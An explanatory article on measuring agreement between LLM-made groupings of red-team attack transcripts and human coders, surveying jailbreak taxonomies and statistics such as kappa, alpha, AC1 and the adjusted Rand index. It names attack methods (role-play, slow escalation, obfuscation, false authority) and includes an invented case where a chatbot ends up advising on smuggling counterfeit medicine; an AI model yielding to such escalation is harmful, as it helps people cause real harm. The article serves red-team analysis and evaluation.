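# Measuring agreement between LLM clustering of attack transcripts and human coders

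## What is compared: attack transcripts, groups and coders

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find out where its safeguards fail. The target is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which may answer questions in a chat window or work as an agent that reads email, edits code and operates other software. An attack that gets past the model's restrictions is called a jailbreak. Every attempt leaves a transcript, the full record of one adversarial conversation or agent run, and transcripts accumulate quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

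At five minutes each, the transcripts of successful attacks alone would take one person about 720 hours to read. Red teams therefore increasingly ask another LLM to group the transcripts by attack method, such as role-play, persuasion or obfuscation (disguising the wording of a request). Developers use the groups to decide which weakness to fix first. This assumes that the groups are roughly the ones a careful human reader would have made, which researchers can check by measuring agreement between the LLM and human coders.

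### The pipeline

A success judge, which can be a person or a model, usually first decides whether each attack succeeded, and this determines which transcripts are analysed. An LLM summarises each of those transcripts in a sentence or two. Software converts the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and a clustering algorithm groups neighbouring summaries. With k-means, the most common algorithm, the analyst chooses the number of groups and the algorithm assigns each summary to the group with the nearest centre. An LLM then reads a sample from each group and names the group, and each transcript takes the name of its summary's group.

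Most of this comes from tools for studying ordinary use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes summarising conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, embedding and clustering the summaries, and naming the clusters. *Urania* (2025), a variant with formal privacy guarantees, reassigns summaries after clustering. It uses k-means to sort about 4,000 summaries into about 70 clusters, which an LLM names. The software then moves each summary to the cluster with the nearest name, and the LLM renames the clusters to suit their new contents. Because a summary can finish in a different cluster from the one k-means assigned, anyone comparing such a system with human coders should use the final assignment.

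Dziemian and colleagues used a longer version of this process. An LLM tagged each submitted attack with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 short descriptions, which k-means grouped into nearly 1,000 clusters. The LLM named each cluster from ten sampled members, a larger model shortened the list, and the researchers inspected the result and settled on 27 strategies. They then assigned these strategies to all the attempts, including failures, to calculate a success rate for each strategy. The human check covered the list of strategies, so it doesn't show whether a given attempt actually used the strategies assigned to it.

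### Three tasks

"The LLM agrees with humans" can refer to at least three different jobs, and people mix them up.

Judging whether an attack succeeded, meaning whether the model did the harmful thing, is a separate task from coding how the attack worked. For *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreaks, three annotators independently judged success in 100 cases and reached a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but the same annotators might not agree as well on how the attacks worked. The two tasks may also need different text. In the 2026 competition, the LLM judge received each conversation without the attacker's text because it only had to assess the agent's final turn. A person could not have coded the attack method from that version.

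When categories are fixed, every coder, human or LLM, works from the same list, defined before the coding began. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) gives a typical example, in which GPT-4o received 35 tactics with their definitions and sorted machine-written attacks into them. Coders' labels are easy to compare in this setup because two coders who mean the same thing use the same name.

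In open grouping, coders sort the transcripts into whatever groups seem right, without a shared list. One may finish with nine groups and another with twenty-four, under names that don't match, so the comparison has to be based on which transcripts each coder put together. If each transcript belongs to exactly one group, the division is a partition, and agreement between partitions needs its own coefficients. Dziemian and colleagues used open grouping to arrive at the 27 strategies, then applied them as fixed categories. An agreement figure for one of those stages would not apply to the other.

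### Method, harm and topic

Take an invented transcript. A user asks a chatbot to play a retired customs officer in a radio drama. For five turns the two of them chat in character about airports and bad coffee. Then the user wants an old smuggling story, then a bit more detail, and by the ninth turn the model is giving advice on moving counterfeit medicine that it would have refused to give in the first. Set it beside two others:

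| Transcript | How the attack works | Harm it aims at | Surface topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the customs officer) | role-play, slow escalation | smuggling counterfeit medicine | radio drama |
| B | role-play | fraudulent emails | office life |
| C | false claim of authority | smuggling counterfeit medicine | pharmacy rules |

A coder who groups by method puts A with B, one who groups by harm puts A with C, and one who groups by topic may keep A, B and C separate. If the instruction was only to "group these attacks", all three coders have followed it, but their agreement will be very low.

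Real data show a similar pattern. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) clustered harmful queries and tactics separately, and found 14 clusters of queries and 9 families of tactics in the same set of successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) mapped embeddings of whole successful attacks, and strategies appeared as sub-clusters within clusters for particular target behaviours. An embedding of a full transcript seems to reflect the attack's goal more strongly than its method, which is a good reason to have the LLM summarise only the method and to cluster those summaries.

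Similar wording can mislead too. Dziemian and colleagues also linked successful attacks whose texts were nearly identical and found five clusters that spanned several scenarios. Four of the five each had attacks from only one participant, so those clusters identify an author and may also identify a method.

### Codebooks and the first taxonomies

Social scientists have long sorted texts by hand, a method called qualitative content analysis. They code the texts, which means assigning passages or whole documents to categories, so that they can count them, compare them and have someone else check the work. The checking depends on a codebook, the written list of categories with definitions and rules for applying them. A good codebook settles routine questions in advance, such as whether a transcript may carry two labels and what to do when it fits no category.

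Mundane details of the labelling task affect agreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) studies harm labels, using long written definitions as the codebook. It reviews all 91 conversations on which the majority of three human annotators disagreed with the majority of three LLMs about the user's intent. One cause was that annotators had treated a multi-label task as single-label and had filed conversations under a neighbouring category.

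People had to build categories of attack methods before anyone could apply them. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, in December 2022 and January 2023, when the activity had no settled name. Two authors annotated three interviews together. A third coder then joined them, and the three divided up ten more interviews and annotated them separately. They then annotated two together, discussed their differences and wrote descriptions for many of the tags. The first author annotated the remaining 13. This produced 265 tags. For attack methods, the team eventually condensed these into 12 strategies and 35 techniques under five broad headings.

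Under that procedure, no interview received two independent codings, so agreement cannot be calculated. This is reasonable for a study aimed at discovery, and the authors say they do not claim an exhaustive list. But the taxonomy describes what attackers said they did, and nobody had yet tested whether people who had not developed it could apply it to transcripts. There were signs that this might be difficult, such as one technique appearing under two strategies. *SoK* (2026), a later review, maps the 2023 entries onto a newer scheme and encounters further problems. Some entries fit several of the new categories, and the review notes that the original text leaves the right category for one entry unclear. Others fit none of them, including asking the model for a new response, which is a way of searching for an attack that works and leaves little trace in the attack itself.

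*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) starts from actual conversations. Its dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful attacks by experienced red teamers. It comes with seven tactics that Scale AI developed over dozens of commercial projects. The red teamer who carried out each attack also chose its label. They know what they were trying to do, which no outside coder can know for certain, but because each conversation has only one label, there is again no second label to compare it with.

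The two schemes also differ in how finely they divide the material. Li and colleagues have a single tactic for framing a request as fictional, urgent or emotionally charged, while Inie and colleagues divide this into several strategies, with separate ones for role-play, invented worlds and persuasion. Two coders could understand a transcript the same way and still produce different groups because one prefers broader categories.

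### Reliability, validity and accuracy

Coding is reliable if coders who work separately from the same instructions put the same transcripts in the same groups. The human baseline is the agreement human coders reach with each other on the same transcripts. An LLM's agreement with humans means little without this baseline, because a score that looks poor may be about as good as people manage.

Validity means that the categories capture the attack's method. Suppose every coder files the customs officer transcript under role-play. A red teamer could rerun the attack without the role-play, keeping only the slow escalation, and the model might still comply. If so, the role-play was incidental, and the coders agreed perfectly on a label that misdescribes why the attack worked, an error that no agreement coefficient could reveal.

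Measuring accuracy requires a reference set of answers treated as correct. Tamkin and colleagues created one by generating 19,476 artificial chats from known categories. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This test is useful, but real attack transcripts don't come with correct labels, so the reference is usually a set of labels that people have discussed and agreed on. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, two annotators independently coded 100 exchanges. They agreed in every case on whether the model had complied, then resolved their differences on finer features. The study used the settled labels to test LLM judges. The annotators' agreement with each other measures reliability, while the LLM's score against the settled labels measures accuracy. The settled labels don't show where the annotators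 first disagreed, so an LLM that gives an answer one annotator abandoned in discussion is counted as wrong.

### What makes attack transcripts hard to code

Attackers combine methods. Dziemian and colleagues found an average of four strategies per attempt, which a partition cannot represent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their jailbreaks can mix tactics but had red teamers submit only the dominant one. This keeps the data simple, but two coders who both see role-play and escalation in the customs officer example may still disagree because they rank the two tactics differently.

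Methods also span many turns. Of the successful attacks that Li and colleagues collected on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 91.62% took more than one turn. One of their seven tactics consists entirely of turns that look harmless in isolation but add up to a harmful request. A coder who skims to the end sees a blunt question and misses the sequence, and an LLM summary can lose it too. The public version of the dataset makes the sequence even harder to follow because the team removed the model's replies before release, so coders have to infer from the attacker's turns how the model moved toward complying.

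Attack transcripts can also be heavily skewed toward one tactic. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, GPT-4o put 214 of 248 attacks from one machine attacker under a single tactic, which was to wrap the request in a detailed story. A second coder could have matched 86.3% of those labels by assigning that tactic to every attack without reading any of them. Correcting for chance is meant to deal with this. The case is extreme because the attacker had come to rely on one tactic during training, but human attackers repeat themselves too. Dziemian and colleagues warn that some participants may have submitted many attempts based on one strategy. The researchers left these in the data because they had no clear way to remove them.

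The second most common tactic in that set of 248 covers only about ten attacks, too few to say much about how well coders agree on it. Some pipelines cannot separate out a rare method. The clustering in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* required at least 15 members per cluster, so a tactic that succeeded 14 times could not have formed its own cluster. A human coder can name a new method after seeing it once, and Inie and colleagues worked on the principle that a method belongs in the taxonomy if even one practitioner uses it.

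## Agreement coefficients for fixed categories

The simplest reliability study has two coders, a codebook with two categories and a pile of transcripts. Say the categories are role-play and other, and the coders have each read the same 100 successful attacks without consulting each other. With invented numbers, their codes might look like this:

| | Coder 2: role-play | Coder 2: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
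| Coder 1: role-play | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Coder 1: other | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The coders agree on 85 + 5 transcripts, so their observed agreement, or percent agreement, is 0.90. For any number of categories, observed agreement is P = Σ pₖₖ, where pₖₖ is the share of transcripts that both coders put in category k.

Percent agreement does not account for chance, so it can be badly misleading. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, illustrates this with three invented observers. Observer A answers yes in 20 of 100 cases. Observer B also answers yes in 20 cases, including 10 of the cases A picked. Observer C always answers no. A agrees with B in 80 cases and with C in 80 cases, even though C could have answered without looking at any of them.

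The usual repair is to estimate how much agreement chance would produce, call it E, and then ask how much of the remaining room the coders have filled:

coefficient = (P − E) / (1 − E)

Agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. Pi, kappa, Fleiss' kappa and AC1 all use this formula, and alpha can be rearranged to fit it. They differ in how they calculate E.

### Pi and kappa

Scott introduced pi in 1955. For pi, chance agreement is how often two coders would agree if each drew labels at random from the same pool, mixed in the average of their actual proportions. If p̄ₖ is the average share of category k, then chance agreement is E = Σ p̄ₖ². Both coders in the example chose role-play 90% of the time, so E = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and pi is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

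Cohen's kappa (1960) calculates the agreement expected by chance, E, from each coder's own category proportions. If p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the shares of items that the two coders put in category k, then E = Σ p₁ₖp₂ₖ. Here the two coders' shares are identical, so kappa is also 0.44.

Kappa and pi differ when the coders use the categories at different rates. Suppose that, out of 100 transcripts, an LLM coder labels 90 as role-play and a human labels only 70, all of which the LLM also labelled role-play. They agree on 80 transcripts. Kappa has E = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 and comes to 0.41. Pi has E = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and comes to 0.38. Kappa is always higher in such cases, because the E of pi exceeds the E of kappa by Σ (p₁ₖ − p₂ₖ)² / 4. For a given level of observed agreement, kappa therefore slightly favours coders who use the categories at different rates, which is an odd property for a measure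 of agreement.

*Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999), repeats the statistician Rebecca Zwick's advice to study such differences before trying to correct for them, since they may reflect a real difference between the coders. In the example above, it is useful to know that the LLM found role-play in 20 transcripts where the human didn't and that the reverse never happened, which the coefficient alone would not show.

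### Fleiss' kappa and alpha

Fleiss extended the calculation in 1971 to any fixed number of coders, r. Each transcript's score is the number of pairs of coders who agree, divided by the total number of pairs. If two of three coders say role-play and the third says other, one of the three pairs agrees, so the transcript scores 1/3. In general, the score is Σ rₖ(rₖ − 1) / (r(r − 1)), where rₖ is the number of coders who chose category k for that transcript. P is the average score over all transcripts, and E is again Σ p̄ₖ², where p̄ₖ is now the share of category k among all the codes.

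Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from the pooled ratings of all coders, as Scott's pi does, so it generalises pi despite its name. With two coders it gives the same 0.44 as pi. The York notes apply it to ten therapists who watched family discussions and classified 40 statements as coming from an adult, a parent or a child. All ten agreed on some statements but used all three categories for others, and kappa was 0.43.

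Krippendorff's alpha is built from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the codes were shuffled and reassigned at random. The two coders produced 200 codes, 180 of them role-play and 20 other. The probability that two codes drawn at random without replacement differ is 2 × (180/200) × (20/199) = 0.181. The coders differed on 0.10 of the transcripts, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45. So far, alpha differs from pi only in drawing without replacement, a small-sample correction that shrinks as the number of transcripts grows.

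The general version of alpha uses a distance δ between two codes. For plain categories, δ is 0 if the codes match and 1 if they don't. Dₒ is the average distance between codes on the same transcript, with each transcript weighted by the number of codes it received, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two codes in the pool. Transcripts with only one code are excluded because they have no pairs to compare.

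Krippendorff, in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, writes that alpha can handle any number of coders, any number of categories, missing data and small samples. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, propose alpha as the standard measure for content analysis. This flexibility matters in red teaming, where an LLM can code every transcript but each human coder may have time for only some of them.

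### AC1

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) assumes instead that a coder either knows where a transcript belongs and classifies it correctly, or doesn't know and guesses. Two coders can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, so E is the probability that at least one guesses, multiplied by the probability that they agree when that happens.

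With two categories, Gwet sets the second probability at 1/2. The first is hard to estimate because nobody can see which codes were guesses, so Gwet substitutes a measure of how evenly the codes are spread, 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of role-play. This equals 1 when half the codes are role-play and falls towards 0 as the codes concentrate in one category. The reasoning is that coders who guess would spread their codes evenly, so a lopsided table suggests that they guessed little. Multiplying this measure by 1/2 gives E = 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 in the example, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. For q categories, E = Σ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / (q − 1).

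With two categories, the expected chance agreement E for AC1 and the E for pi always add up to 1. As a table becomes more lopsided, E therefore rises for pi and falls for AC1.

| Coefficient | What "chance" means | Value for cells 85, 5, 5, 5 | Value for cells 45, 5, 5, 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pi, Fleiss' kappa | all coders draw from one shared pool | 0.44 | 0.80 |
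| Kappa | each coder draws from a separate pool | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Alpha | someone shuffles the actual codes | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | some unknown share of codes are guesses | 0.88 | 0.80 |

### The prevalence effect

The last column describes two coders who also disagree on ten transcripts out of 100, but whose transcripts are half role-play and half other. Kappa is 0.80 there and 0.44 in the lopsided set, a gap that can arise even if the coders are no different. When 90% of the codes are role-play, codes drawn at random from the pool agree 82% of the time. That leaves 18 percentage points of possible agreement above chance, and ten disagreements remove more than half of them. With an even split, 50 points are left, and the same ten disagreements remove a fifth.

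The York notes derive the general relationship. Suppose each coder is right with probability q, whatever the true category, and the coders' errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so P = q² + (1 − q)², and the mix of transcripts doesn't enter into it. Kappa, however, comes to

κ = t(1 − t) / [ q(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)² + t(1 − t) ]

where t is the true share of role-play. The term t(1 − t) is largest at one half and shrinks towards zero at either end, and kappa shrinks with it unless the coders are perfect. Here is the result for two coders who are each right 95% of the time:

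| True share of role-play | Expected agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

Attack transcripts can easily be this lopsided. GPT-4o, for example, put 214 of 248 machine-written attacks under a single tactic. A kappa value therefore applies only to the set of transcripts it was computed from. If a team adds extra examples of rare methods to give coders practice, kappa will be higher in that sample than in the full collection. The human baseline and the agreement between LLM and humans also have to be measured on the same transcripts, or any difference between them may come only from a different mix of attacks.

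### Is it a flaw?

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called it a paradox that two observers can agree nearly all the time and still get a low kappa. Gwet gives an extreme example in which two raters classify 125 people as plus or minus. Both say plus for 118 people, and they disagree about the other 7. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Gwet considers such a value difficult to justify. He thinks pi and kappa go wrong by treating every rating as a potential guess, when people who agree this often are probably guessing very little. AC1 for the same data is 0.94. Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is the better choice for categorical data, using the case of two raters and two categories.

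Krippendorff defends the low value. He holds that reliability concerns whether an analyst can rely on the codes to tell one kind of case from another, and data with almost no variation contain little information about that. Gwet's own example illustrates this, since seven people received a minus from one of the two raters and none received it from both. If minus stood for "attack without role-play", a red team that wanted to study those attacks could not tell from the codes which transcripts to open.

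AC1 can score an observer who ignores the cases above one who examines them. In the York notes, observers A and B both examined the cases, while C always said no. Kappa is 0.37 for A and B and 0 for A and C, but AC1 is 0.71 for A and B and 0.76 for A and C. AC1 would also be high for the 248 machine-written attacks if a second coder gave every one of them the most common label. With all other tactics counted as "other", AC1 with GPT-4o's codes would be 0.84, while kappa would be 0.

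The dispute has become heated. Zhao, Liu and Deng, in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, analysed 22 measures of agreement, 18 of which correct for chance, and concluded that every one rests on some unrealistic assumption about coders. Krippendorff replied that most of their discoveries came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, a rejoinder, argues that alpha rests on more of these assumptions than any other index. By 2016, when *Do not force agreement* appeared as another reply to Krippendorff, the two sides were arguing about what "intercoder reliability" means. They need different measures because his critics define it as the degree of agreement among judges, while he defines it as whether the resulting data can be trusted for later analysis.

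For grouping attack transcripts, Krippendorff's definition seems closer to what people need. The groups are meant to separate methods, and a coefficient that gives 0.84 to a coder who separates nothing is a poor measure of whether they do. But a low kappa on lopsided data is weak evidence against the coders, because it rests on very few transcripts. It helps to report agreement for each category. In the first table, when one coder chose "role-play", the other agreed 94% of the time, compared with 50% for "other". Those two figures explain why kappa and AC1 are so far apart, and they show which part of the codebook to look at.

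### Tests with known answers

Arguments about E would be easier to settle if we knew how much of the coders' agreement was due to chance, so Gwet simulated raters whose rate of guessing was known. Two artificial raters classified 20, 60, 80 or 100 cases, of which 95% were truly plus. Each rater guessed with a set probability and was otherwise right, and each condition was repeated 500 times. When both raters guessed 5% of the time, kappa fell short of the true reliability by 32% to 39%. When one of them guessed 20% of the time, it fell short by 56% to 60%. AC1 was never off by more than about 2%. But the artificial raters followed the theory behind AC1 exactly, so the simulation couldn't show whether real coders behave that way.

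*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which more than 300 raters in 53 cities judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers. They varied the number of categories (2, 4, 6 or 8), the difficulty (eight levels, from a difference of eight pixels down to one) and the skew (50–50, 75–25 or 99–1). From 9,950 pairs of judgements they assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each. They designed the bars so that people who guessed would choose between the two longest, so guessers should agree on the right answer about as often as on the wrong one. They therefore took chance agreement to be twice the agreement on wrong answers, and true reliability to be the remaining agreement.

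| | Average value | Average error | Variation in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.56 | – | – |
| Percent agreement | 0.69 | 0.13 | 84% |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 72% |
| Pi | 0.24 | 0.33 | 31% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.32 | 31% |
| Alpha | 0.24 | 0.32 | 31% |

Percent agreement, which almost every textbook warns against, was the best predictor of true reliability, and AC1 came closest to the true values. Kappa showed the prevalence effect that its formula predicts, dropping from 0.37 to 0.04 as the category split went from 50–50 to 99–1, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55. Actual chance agreement depended mostly on difficulty, rising from 2% on the easiest comparisons to 38% on the hardest, while kappa's estimate of it fell from 63% to 51%.

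Kappa does poorly partly because of how Zhao and colleagues define true reliability. Suppose two categories are equally common and two raters are each right with probability q, with unrelated errors. True reliability is then 2q − 1, while kappa is (2q − 1)². For raters who are right 90% of the time, true reliability is 0.80 and kappa is 0.64, so kappa is lower even without skew. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap in the 50–50 sessions, where kappa averaged 0.37 and true reliability averaged 0.55. Kappa's further drop to 0.04 is the prevalence effect.

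The experiment also showed a problem with AC1. Its average rose from 0.47 with two categories to 0.66 with eight, although true reliability barely changed (0.54 to 0.58) and raters rarely chose the short bars that made up the extra categories. Codebooks for attack methods can cause the same distortion. If two coders use only two categories from a list of seven and produce the cells 45, 5, 5 and 45, AC1 is 0.89, but it falls to 0.80 if the five unused categories are removed from the list.

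Other tests have produced different rankings. *Factors affecting intercoder reliability*, a simulation that varied prevalence and rater bias, ranked Maxwell's RE, a less common coefficient, above alpha, pi, kappa and AC1. Judging bars on a screen is also very different from coding a nine-turn conversation in which role-play blends into persuasion and there may be no right answer. The raters in the bar experiment were presumably trying to answer correctly, but an LLM coder that falls back on the most common label would behave more like Observer C, and percent agreement would then perform much less well.

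### How attack transcripts strain the assumptions

Cohen designed kappa for categories that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so each transcript fits exactly one. Attack transcripts meet neither condition, because attackers combine methods and some known methods fit no category in later taxonomies. A residual category such as "other" makes any list exhaustive, but it can hide disagreement. If one coder chooses it because of an obfuscated request and the other because of a false claim of authority, their choices count as agreement.

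Agreement also depends on how finely the codebook divides the methods. In one example from the York notes, merging "no" and "don't know" answers to a question about coughing raises percent agreement from 73% to 78% but lowers kappa from 0.41 to 0.39. In another, doctors and health visitors rated patients' health on four levels, and merging neighbouring levels raised kappa from 0.13 to 0.31. Kappa tends to rise when the merged categories are ones that coders confuse with each other, and to fall when errors are scattered. A codebook that merges role-play with invented worlds may well produce a higher kappa than one that separates them, even if nobody read the transcripts more carefully.

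The units should also be independent. Banerjee and colleagues discuss studies in which two doctors examine both eyes of each patient. Treating the eyes of 100 patients as 200 independent units makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because a person's two eyes tend to resemble each other. Similarly, in red teaming, one attacker may submit dozens of transcripts from the same template. Suppose the five transcripts that only Coder 1 called role-play are copies of a single attack. Counting that disagreement once changes the cells to 85, 1, 5 and 5 and raises kappa from 0.44 to 0.59.

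Pi and alpha treat the coders as interchangeable, so it makes no difference who supplied which code. This suits a study of whether an LLM could replace one of several human coders, since an LLM that overuses a category is a worse replacement and should score lower. (All of these coefficients also assume that coders work independently, and whether LLMs do is a serious question.) The coefficients are unsuitable if the human codes serve as the standard, because they are symmetric: swapping the LLM and the human leaves the value unchanged, so it can't show which of them missed a case. In the earlier example, the LLM coded role-play 90 times and the human 70. If the human is correct, the LLM found every case of role-play and raised 20 false alarms, which is more useful to know than that kappa was 0.41.

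### Several methods in one transcript

When coders may assign several methods to a transcript, the easiest solution is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate one kappa per label. This shows which definitions work and which need rewriting. However, most labels are absent from most transcripts, so each kappa is subject to the prevalence effect. Suppose each coder finds obfuscation in 4 transcripts out of 100, and only 2 of those are the same. They agree on 96 transcripts, and kappa is 0.48. If the second coder had also found obfuscation in one more of the transcripts the first coder marked, that single judgement would have raised kappa by 0.17, to 0.65.

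The alternative is to treat the whole set of labels as one code and calculate alpha with a distance that gives partial credit. A common choice is MASI ("measuring agreement on set-valued items"), which Rebecca Passonneau developed for linguistic annotation. The MASI distance is 1 minus the product of two numbers. The first is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. The second is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share no labels.

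If one coder records {role-play, obfuscation} and the other records only {role-play}, the overlap is 1/2 and one set contains the other, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. For {role-play, obfuscation} and {role-play, persuasion}, the distance is 1 − 1/3 × 1/3 = 8/9. MASI is fairly strict, since missing one of two labels already gives two thirds of the maximum distance. The Jaccard distance, which uses only the overlap, is 1/2 for the first pair.

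The choice of distance function can change alpha noticeably. Suppose two coders label 100 transcripts. Both record {role-play} on 50, {role-play, obfuscation} on 15 and {persuasion} on 15. On the remaining 20, one records {role-play} and the other {role-play, obfuscation}. Alpha is 0.64 if any mismatch counts as full disagreement, 0.71 with MASI and 0.75 with Jaccard. Partial credit doesn't always raise alpha, because it also reduces the expected disagreement. Without the persuasion transcripts, only one kind of mismatch is possible, and all three versions of alpha are identical.

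Weighted kappa, Cohen's 1968 extension for disagreements that differ in seriousness, presents the same temptation. In the York data on patients' health, kappa is 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with one standard set of weights and 0.35 with another. The notes recommend choosing the weights before seeing the data and reporting them with the result. The distance in alpha should be chosen and reported the same way.

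### What counts as good agreement

Most papers that call a kappa "substantial" use the bands from Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977): poor (below 0), slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). The paper is mainly about statistical methods, with an example from the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. Banerjee and colleagues point out that Landis and Koch themselves called the bands "clearly arbitrary", and that other researchers turned them into standards anyway. The names of the bands also vary, and *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers a version by the statistician Douglas Altman, partly because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. In Altman's version, "substantial" becomes "good".

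Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter. He recommends relying on data at 0.80 or above, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discarding anything lower. His thresholds are also better reasoned, because he argues that the minimum should rise with the seriousness of the consequences of a mistaken conclusion. The specific numbers are a convention for people who don't know those consequences. A red team often has some idea of them, and can tolerate more error when it uses groups to decide which transcripts to read first than when it uses them to announce that a certain method no longer works.

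The coders in the first table have a kappa of 0.44 and an alpha of 0.45. Landis and Koch would call this agreement "moderate", while Krippendorff would discard the data. The coders' AC1 of 0.88 would count as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch bands, but those bands were intended for kappa, not AC1.

Kappa also depends on things other than the coders' accuracy, which fixed bands don't account for. If two coders are each right 95% of the time, their agreement is "almost perfect" when half the transcripts are role-play and "slight" when 99% are. The number of attack methods in the codebook also matters. If two coders are each right 85% of the time, with equally common categories and errors spread evenly among them, the expected kappa is 0.49 ("moderate") with two categories and 0.69 ("substantial") with ten.

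## Agreement coefficients for open grouping

Kappa, alpha and AC1 all depend on whether two coders gave a transcript the same label, but open grouping has no shared labels. One coder's "fiction" group may contain the same transcripts as another's "pretend scenarios" group, half of them, or some of them along with others.

In a 1974 paper, Robert Brennan and Richard Light set out to measure agreement between observers who sort the same people into categories of their own making. Popping (2019), in *Introduction to Interrater Agreement for Nominal Data*, sees this mainly as a step towards a shared list of categories. The investigator finds out where the raters' categories differ and uses that to define the categories for the actual study. A red team can use an LLM's groups in the same way, or it can use them as they stand, in which case it needs to know how closely they match the groups a person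 would have made.

### Counting pairs

Brennan and Light's solution was to ignore the names of the groups and look at pairs. Suppose, for example, that two observers have each sorted the same 15 children into three groups:

| | Observer 2: X | Observer 2: Y | Observer 2: Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer 1: A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Observer 1: B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Observer 1: C | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
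| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Fifteen children make 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. The observers agree about a pair if both put the two children together or both keep them apart. The two cells of four children contain six pairs each and the cell of three contains three, so both observers put the same 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 pairs together. Each observer made three groups of five, with ten pairs in each group, and so put 30 pairs together. Each observer therefore put together 15 pairs that the other kept apart. Both kept the remaining 60 pairs apart.

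The observers agree on 15 + 60 = 75 of the 105 pairs, or 71%. This proportion is the Rand index, which William Rand proposed in 1971.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the children were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes as Observer 2's, any two children would be in the same group with probability 30/105. On average, 30 × 30/105 = 8.57 of the 30 pairs that Observer 1 joined would be together, and 75 × 75/105 = 53.57 of the 75 pairs that Observer 1 separated would be apart. The expected agreement is the sum, 62.14 pairs.

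Brennan and Light used this kind of comparison to test for significance. When the 15 children are grouped at random, the number of agreed pairs has a standard deviation of 4.52, so the observed 75 is 2.85 standard deviations above the expected value (z = 2.85). Chance rarely produces that much agreement. But z also rises with the number of children, even if the observers agree no better, so a red team with thousands of transcripts would get a high z from very weak agreement.

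The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures the strength of agreement by putting the same two numbers into the usual formula:

ARI = (75 − 62.14) / (105 − 62.14) = 0.30

It is 1 when the two partitions are identical and averages 0 when someone deals the items at random. The standard version comes from Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, who also pointed out that a correction published the year before rested on an incorrect assumption. For any two partitions, let N be the number of pairs, P and Q the numbers of pairs that each coder joined, and T the number that both joined. Then

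ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

and for the children this is (15 − 8.57) / (30 − 8.57), again 0.30.

### The ARI is kappa on pairs

The counts also fit into a table of the kind used for kappa, with pairs in place of transcripts and "together" and "apart" as the two categories:

| | Observer 2: together | Observer 2: apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer 1: together | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Observer 1: apart | 15 | 60 | 75 |
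| Total | 30 | 75 | 105 |

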